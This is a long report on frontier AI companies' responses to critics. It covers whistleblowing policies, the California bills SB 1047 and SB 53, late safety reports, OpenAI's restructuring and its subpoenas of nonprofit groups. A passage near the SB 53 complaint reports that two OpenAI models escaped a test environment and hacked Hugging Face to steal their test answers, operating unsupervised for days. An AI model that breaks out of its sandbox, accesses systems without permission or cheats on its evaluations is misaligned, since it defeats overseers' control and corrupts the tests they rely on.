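In December 2025 Anthropic became the second company to publish a whistleblowing policy, though it covered only breaches of the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company for acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, because SB 53 had already passed, and the EU's code of practice for AI gives publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record*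 (2025). AIWI had also been campaigning for publication since July, with more than 35 signatories.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, responded when Transformer asked whether they would. One AI company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

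### What SB 1047 would have required

Some of the letter's signers did not think voluntary promises were enough. William Saunders (2024) told a Senate hearing that September that he had left OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions" about AI as capable as humans. He wanted mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body.

California was then closer than Congress to passing such a law. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or used more than a set amount of computing power. According to Telecom Live's *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs*, developers would have had to test these models for safety and plan how to turn them off if they went awry. The bill also required each developer to adopt a "safety and security protocol", similar to the frameworks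 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written, and to be honest with the public about it. If a model contributed to a disaster, the quality of the protocol would affect the extent of the developer's liability. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required audits, safety incident reports, and identity checks on cloud computing customers.

OpenAI objected that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. xAI eventually supported the bill.

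Anthropic bargained. In the summer it sent a "Support if Amended" letter, which offered its support in return for changes. In August a committee of the State Assembly amended the bill, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei's letter shows which of the company's objections had been successful:

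| What Anthropic objected to | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division that would issue prescriptive guidance | Division abolished, with some of its powers moved to another state agency, GovOps |
| Enforcement before any harm had occurred | Much narrower, though the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Concern not addressed |
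| Short deadlines for reporting safety incidents | Concern not addressed |
| "Overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" | Concern not addressed |

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to make AI safe, so the state should give companies reasons to find them and avoid prescribing methods that might soon be out of date. It thought detailed rules might make sense in two or three years. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it wasn't certain and never asked Newsom to sign.

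The objection to whistleblower protections is in some tension with Anthropic's request a few weeks earlier that critics keep up the pressure. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing such protections because they feared for their trade secrets. A company can sincerely want staff to speak up and still prefer its own policy, which it can interpret and revise, to a right that an employee could enforce in court.

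Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, so it placed no company under the legal duty that was its supporters' central demand. This report therefore counts that demand as unmatched.

The legislature seems to have acted on Anthropic's criticism. Anthropic raised its objections before the bill was amended, and the amendments addressed two of the main ones. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) credits the company with helping to influence the revisions. Anthropic was not the only critic, so it may not deserve credit for every change. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had also written to Newsom with "serious concerns" and told the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that substantial problems remained after the amendments. Their opposition also makes it harder to attribute the veto to the companies, since Newsom was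 hearing objections from members of his own party.

### Why OpenAI settled in days and the bill failed

OpenAI could change its exit agreements without anyone else's permission, and it had little to lose by doing so. By its own account, it had never carried out its threat to take back people's shares. SB 1047 would have subjected developers to audits and liability that no company executive could later withdraw, and its opponents could stop it by persuading the governor to veto it.

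OpenAI was also under pressure from its own employees. Vox's first report caused "a firestorm" inside the company, where employees often received most of their pay in equity. People who had never worried about AI safety now had a personal reason to object, and OpenAI needed to keep them. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI listens to safety critics than it first appears, because the company may have been responding mainly to employees who feared for their savings.

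No one publicly defended the exit agreements. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". SB 1047, by contrast, divided people who agreed that the risks were serious, and a company could oppose it without seeming to have something to hide.

The Right to Warn letter helps separate these explanations because the same people made all four demands on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up most of the contract clauses and opened or expanded reporting channels that they control, but neither promised to tolerate employees who publish confidential information as a last resort. The loss of control over company secrets, unlike the letter's tone or its signers' reputation, can explain why the companies treated that demand differently.

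OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all already had frameworks of the kind SB 1047 required, but only Anthropic came to support the bill, so the cost of complying does not fully explain the split. Anthropic may have taken the danger more seriously. It may also have seen an advantage in a law that bound its rivals, since Amodei complained to Newsom that some companies had adopted no framework and that others had been vague about theirs. Liability was probably a large part of what the others disliked, since no individual AI company openly opposed SB 53, which California passed a year later with far fewer liability provisions.

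## Missing safety reports, revised frameworks and OpenAI's restructuring (2025)

By 2025 frontier AI companies had made so many written promises that critics could often ask them to keep one. Google had promised to report on its safety tests. OpenAI had published rules for handling dangerous models, and a nonprofit with a charitable mission controlled the company. That spring, critics accused both companies of backing away from these promises. In September California enacted SB 53, which made some of the voluntary promises binding. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it.

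### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three pledges that the company appeared to have broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It accepted a similar G7 code that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also required it to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments helped assess its models.

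Google first explained that the release was only "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that Google used such limited releases to collect feedback and would publish a model card, which describes a model and its tests, at the full launch. But TIME points out that days earlier Google had made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not say whether British or American government testers had seen the model.

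Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, with only a brief section on safety. In Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its tests. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments.

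In that first version, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised additional reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages and included results from specific tests, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them. In the version updated on 9 May, Google had replaced the promise of regular reports with a statement that model cards "may be updated from time-to-time". A longer technical report followed in June. PauseAI complains in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that none of these documents named the testers or disclosed whether governments were involved.

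PauseAI wants development halted, but its June protest and the August letter from about 60 parliamentarians demanded a reform, asking Google to honour commitments it had already signed. Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the British government's AI Security Institute. It also named three outside testers to TIME. Its reply did not attack PauseAI.

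| What PauseAI and the parliamentarians asked for | What Google did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use | Did not address this in its reply |
| A timetable for future safety reports | Gave none in its reply, but published safety results for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, at release |
| The names of outside testers for each model, and the dates of their tests | Named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and disclosed that the UK institute got access only after the release |

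The disclosure about the UK institute made Google look worse, because an institute that first sees a model after its release cannot warn anyone beforehand. Late access did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, though, which call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

Google probably did act on the demand for names, since it had avoided the question in April but answered when the parliamentarians' letter raised it again. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms on its website as testers of its models, including Gemini 3. Naming them was a small concession, and Google did not provide the testing dates the parliamentarians had requested.

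The evidence that critics got Google to publish its reports more promptly is weaker. A comment on the newsletter thezvi credited Google with publishing Gemini 3's safety results alongside the model, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered severe risks separately. By then, however, European rules for the most capable models had come into force, and SB 53 was weeks from taking effect.

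### OpenAI's and xAI's missing reports

Like Google, OpenAI released a product before publishing its safety report. The report for its Deep Research tool came 22 days after the tool's release in February 2025, the same delay as Google's. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was "not a frontier model".

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly, although their own employers were competitors and OpenAI had a patchy record itself. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directed the Center for AI Safety, replied on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. On 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had still not released a safety report. The model card that xAI eventually put online bears the date 20 August. It came after the criticism and supplied roughly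 what the critics had asked for, but xAI did not credit them, so the case that it acted on the criticism rests mostly on timing.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before Google's first model card. It sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to such harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

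The most disputed passage covers what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In that case, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its own requirements, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
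- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to prove it.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected the reactions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose.

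Others objected that OpenAI had stopped testing for persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models began to pose them. But an outside safety researcher, who asked not to be named, thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

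In the framework, OpenAI answered the race-to-the-bottom objection by saying it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. On persuasion, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the framework would now track only risks that met five criteria, such as being measurable and severe, and that OpenAI would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The framework also partly answers Adler's complaint. Fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think they have become significantly more capable.

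The conditions on the rival clause are stricter than Marcus's remark suggests, but they do not remove the problem. If OpenAI only has to be more careful than the least careful company, that company sets the minimum. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but once a rival has released a dangerous model, the overall risk is already higher and OpenAI's contribution looks smaller. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met. The clause is close to the "white knight clause" that Simeon Campos criticised in 2023, and Anthropic explicitly rejected this excuse in its first RSP. OpenAI did not withdraw the clause in response to criticism.

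### Who would control OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. From 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control of the company.

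In April 2025, the open letter *Not For Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan. Its signers included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton. A coalition of California nonprofits also pressed the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general.

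The announcement left open how much control the nonprofit would have in practice. In June The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of evidence about the company's governance, leadership and culture. In August The Midas Project organised an open letter with seven questions for OpenAI, including whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit and whether it would keep the caps on investors' returns. That month OpenAI began to subpoena some of its nonprofit critics.

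The critics could only make requests, whereas the attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop OpenAI from diverting charitable assets. This gave them a strong position in negotiations. They had no general power to tell an AI company how to test its models or when to release them, but OpenAI accepted safety terms in return for being allowed to restructure.

Both offices let the plan proceed on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, and its chair does not sit on the company's board. Nonprofit control therefore continues, as the critics wanted, but the rule that puts the mission first covers only safety and security, and the caps on investors' returns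 are gone.

OpenAI acted on the demand for nonprofit control within weeks, gave up a structure it had publicly argued for, and acknowledged outside influence. But the attorneys general, unlike the letter writers, could have blocked the plan, so the critics' main achievement may have been to persuade those officials or strengthen their bargaining position.

### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike its predecessor, it creates no new liability for the harm that AI systems cause, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue:

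- They must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage.
- They must follow that framework and may not make misleading statements about whether they do.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

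The law firm Steptoe adds that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and it noted that the bill formalised practices that it and other developers already followed. Anthropic therefore had less to lose from SB 53 than from SB 1047. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill.

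OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 without openly opposing it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI argued for fewer state requirements because of the cost to small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The bill's revenue threshold already exempts such companies from its main duties.

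### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by skipping safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their safety research.

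*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The company argued that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which this model had not shown. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

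The framework's text favours the critics, though not conclusively. A table lists the risk at each threshold in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy, which is mentioned in the risk column instead. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard applies only where the risk beside it exists, but the requirement itself does not state that exception.

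OpenAI could also point out that it classified the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was High. A company should not be worse off for being cautious. But OpenAI said in its report on the model that the classification activated "the associated safeguards", so it is fair to ask which safeguards those were.

Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own safety plan and can change it when necessary, but it must follow the plan and be honest about it. The law therefore gives critics a legal argument when a company breaks its framework, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

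That July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test. They reportedly operated on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on its February defence, because these models clearly had long-range autonomy. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that at least one of them had reached the Critical threshold, which would trigger the framework's conditional halt. OpenAI did not answer, but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Johnston acknowledged that the threshold's wording left room for dispute here too, since it refers to exploits "of all severity levels".

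In August OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These measures were close to what Calvin had asked for a few weeks earlier, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a better explanation for them than his questions.

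OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to secure them better throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the Hugging Face hack had not triggered any disclosure rule. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That protection would be limited unless California also lowered the revenue threshold.

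Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident that month, and he served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit concerns the year's cybersecurity incidents, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, so it may never resolve whether The Midas Project read the framework correctly.

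## OpenAI's subpoenas of nonprofit critics (from August 2025)

In August 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to let OpenAI restructure, the company began subpoenaing nonprofits that had criticised it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge, reported that at least seven groups had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk or another competitor was secretly paying for the campaigns against it. Several recipients thought OpenAI wanted to intimidate them.

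### How Musk's lawsuit reached outsiders

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. In an American civil case, lawyers for either side can send one, without first getting a judge's approval, to anyone outside the case who may have relevant evidence. That person can object in writing, and the lawyers must then ask a judge to enforce the demand or drop it.

Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued the company in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the suit that June, and two months later filed a broader one in federal court, accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. The case was mainly about what OpenAI's founders had promised him a decade earlier, and a small policy group in 2025 would have had little evidence about that.

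OpenAI's claims against Musk gave it a reason to seek information from its nonprofit critics. In its countersuit of 9 April, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation" that included press attacks, lawsuits and a "sham bid" of $97.4 billion for its assets. If Musk had also been secretly paying nonprofits to attack the company, that would have been evidence of the campaign.

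OpenAI also counted the 2023 call for a pause as part of the campaign. It wrote that Musk had backed a six-month moratorium only days after quietly incorporating xAI, and that the moratorium would have served to "stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". This is a fair point about Musk's interests, but it poorly describes a letter addressed to every company and doesn't explain why thousands of other people signed.

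District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025), published on 13 August. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* adds that she would not weigh the alleged harassment until the first phase of the trial, on Musk's claims, had finished. OpenAI's subpoenas reached The Midas Project six days after The Star's report. OpenAI was collecting evidence for a dispute that the court had put off until at least the following spring.

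### The seven groups

Encode is the only one of the seven known to have taken part in the case. It supported some of Musk's arguments and filed an amicus brief, which gives the judge an outsider's view of a legal question, on whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the groups, wrote that three others had not filed such a brief. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces Page's posts and most of the public argument.

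| Group | What it had done | Part in Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Backed two open letters about the restructuring and lobbied for SB 53 | Filed an amicus brief |
| The Midas Project | Organised one of those letters and co-published *The OpenAI Files* | None |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Backed the *Not For Private Gain* letter | None |
| Ekō, a campaigning organisation | Ran its own petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | None |
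| San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder | Asked California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets | No brief mentioned by Field |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Petitioned against the restructuring | No brief mentioned by Field |
| Future of Life Institute | Published the 2023 pause letter, which Musk signed | No brief mentioned by Field |

### What OpenAI asked for

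Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published all nine requests to Encode so that people could judge the requests for themselves. Six concerned Musk or a takeover of OpenAI. They covered his involvement in founding Encode, in its advocacy, and in an open letter it had backed; any messages between him and Encode about OpenAI; any money he had given Encode; and any documents about his or anyone else's bid for OpenAI.

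Two of the six also named Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Meta was named because Musk had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance the bid, according to a court filing described in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid. Meta also received a subpoena and objected to it.

The remaining three requests covered material that need have nothing to do with Musk:

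- every source of Encode's funding, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, including possible changes to them
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

The California legislature was still debating SB 53 when the subpoena arrived. If Encode had fully complied with the last request, OpenAI would have learned whom Encode was talking to about a bill that OpenAI was trying to change. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the *Right to Warn* letter, pointed out that the bill protected whistleblowers and that some of the messages involved former OpenAI employees.

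OpenAI asked The Midas Project to identify all its funders and to hand over everything it held on OpenAI's governance, along with documents on investments in OpenAI. OpenAI did not ask about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder and only employee, said the request in practice meant a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The group's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff, who had been sources for *The OpenAI Files*, and private details about people who had signed the open letter.

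Field reports that OpenAI also sought documents from LASST on two other California bills. The governor had already vetoed one, SB 1047, and the other, AB 501, might have barred the restructuring. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said that OpenAI asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then asked for everything connected to OpenAI's own structure. She called this "clearly a fishing expedition".

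### How the subpoenas arrived and what they cost

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy knocked at the door in August 2025 as Calvin was sitting down to dinner with his wife, and the visit surprised him. Kwon later said that OpenAI's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

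Johnston was in California on the evening of 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma messaged that a man was at the door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, again one for the organisation and one for him. OpenAI also subpoenaed Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in August, and the institute itself on 2 October.

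Responding to a subpoena is expensive even for someone with nothing to hide. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the groups would have to pay lawyers either to search their records or to fight the demand in court. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the bills. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

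The Midas Project suffered more lasting harm when Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas. Every insurer turned him down, at least one of them expressly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. OpenAI may not have foreseen the refusals, but they may matter more than the subpoenas themselves, because an organisation that publishes accusations against large companies needs such insurance.

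There is less evidence that the subpoenas silenced anyone. Calvin held back the full story until after the governor signed SB 53, but he told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he waited to protect the bill, because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He published it on 10 October, and it spread widely and brought the groups far more attention than they usually get.

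### OpenAI's defence

Kwon replied to Calvin the same day and later answered questions about Johnston. He presented the subpoenas as a normal part of defending against Musk, who he said was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. Kwon said Encode had inserted itself into the litigation as one of the first outsiders to file in support of Musk, and had not "fully disclosed" its funding. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in hurting the company. He added that a group with nothing relevant to hand over could say so.

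He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing groups that had not joined the case. After Musk sued, several organisations, some of them newly formed, had campaigned against the restructuring that Musk opposed. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

On SB 53, Kwon said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down, and that the hundreds of other words in the subpoena made its real purpose clear. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill, saying it had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin disputes that description. Kwon added that OpenAI had told its staff they were free to support SB 1047.

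Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued more broadly that the public should know if the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, because those stakes could be worth billions of dollars. She said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* takes her comments from a San Francisco Standard report.

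The suspicion had some basis. Musk had looked for partners against OpenAI, and some of the investors behind his bid remained unidentified. Meta, another competitor, had also openly opposed the restructuring, and *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move* includes its petition. If a billionaire were paying for an apparently independent campaign against a rival, readers of the campaign's open letters would want to know.

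But opposing the restructuring was weak evidence of a link to Musk, because so many people opposed it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied to Kwon that most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. Page noted that an amicus brief doesn't make its author a party to a case, that nonprofits file such briefs all the time, and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered similar cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this. But Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" was extremely hyperbolic.

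### Did Musk fund any of the groups?

Kwon and O'Leary mostly asked about funding and offered little evidence of their own. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta, and some of their denials are easier to check than others.

The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, according to its tax filing. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," Johnston said. The San Francisco Foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. According to Page, Encode had also included information about its funding in the brief that Kwon gave as the reason for suspicion.

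There is little evidence about Ekō and LASST beyond their denials. Page observed that both had publicly criticised Musk, as had Encode and The Midas Project. That makes them unlikely fronts for him, though it doesn't rule out a donation from him.

OpenAI subpoenaed the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and also made complaints about it. One of OpenAI's clues to a link with Musk, who runs Tesla, was that the Coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The house's owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after their street, which used to be called Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it. Their explanation removes the address as evidence of a link to Musk, but it doesn't show who funds the Coalition.

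The Future of Life Institute is the only one on the list with a well-known financial connection to Musk, who gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, so OpenAI had a better reason to ask it about Musk than to ask the others. Encode has an indirect connection, since it lists the institute among its funders. But Musk made his donation ten years before the subpoenas, when he was helping to found OpenAI, so it is not evidence that he paid for a campaign against the company in 2025.

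### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas on X. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great." He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him over matters that were already public. He wrote that OpenAI should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

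Achiam compared the episode with OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which he considered the company's worst crisis so far. He called Daniel Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" for resisting them, and said his colleagues' quick efforts to fix the problem had reassured him at the time. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy".

This time OpenAI did not reverse itself. Kwon defended the subpoenas twice without apologising or offering to narrow them. One likely reason is that the subpoenas did not threaten employees' savings, as the exit agreements had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about them. Achiam's post shows that at least one senior employee could object in public, but nobody could credit him with any later change in OpenAI's conduct.

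### What happened in court

A judge had at first allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid and his past plans for the company. In August the court began to reconsider, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (evidence-gathering) that OpenAI sought. Malay Mail (2025) reports that Musk's lawyers had also complained about OpenAI's "expansive discovery", which they called irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to reject that argument.

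On 29 August, a magistrate judge barred OpenAI from gathering further evidence at that stage about Musk's bid or any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Nearly five weeks later, the Future of Life Institute received a subpoena that its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, described as "quite broad".

Calvin cites the magistrate's criticism as support for the nonprofits, and it does suggest that the court thought OpenAI was asking for too much. But the ruling concerned the bid and Meta, and did not settle whether OpenAI was entitled to a list of Encode's donors or to its messages about SB 53. No judge seems to have decided that, because OpenAI never pressed its demands in court. Encode sent a formal objection explaining why it would not hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied.

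Kwon gave a similar account of the outcome, writing that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. He added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI had asked for, after lawyers told him the requests were unreasonable.

OpenAI did not pursue the documents, perhaps because it lost interest once the groups denied any link to Musk, or because it expected a judge to refuse the broadest requests. The first explanation would fit Kwon's remark that the groups could simply say they had no such link. Either way, OpenAI had little need for Encode's messages about SB 53 in its case against Musk, since it defended itself without them.

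The 2026 trial was never likely to reveal who funded the nonprofits. In January, Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's claims to a jury, and OpenAI again called the lawsuit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). But according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*, the jury had a narrower task, which was to decide whether Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had lied about their intention to keep OpenAI a nonprofit when Musk donated $38 million.

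Musk's bid had been central to OpenAI's counterclaims but played little part in the trial. Atkins (2026), in *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*, reports that on 1 May the judge criticised one of Musk's own lawyers for drawing out "waste of time" testimony about it. A verdict on the founders' promises could not settle whether Musk was behind Encode or The Midas Project.

### Views or leverage?

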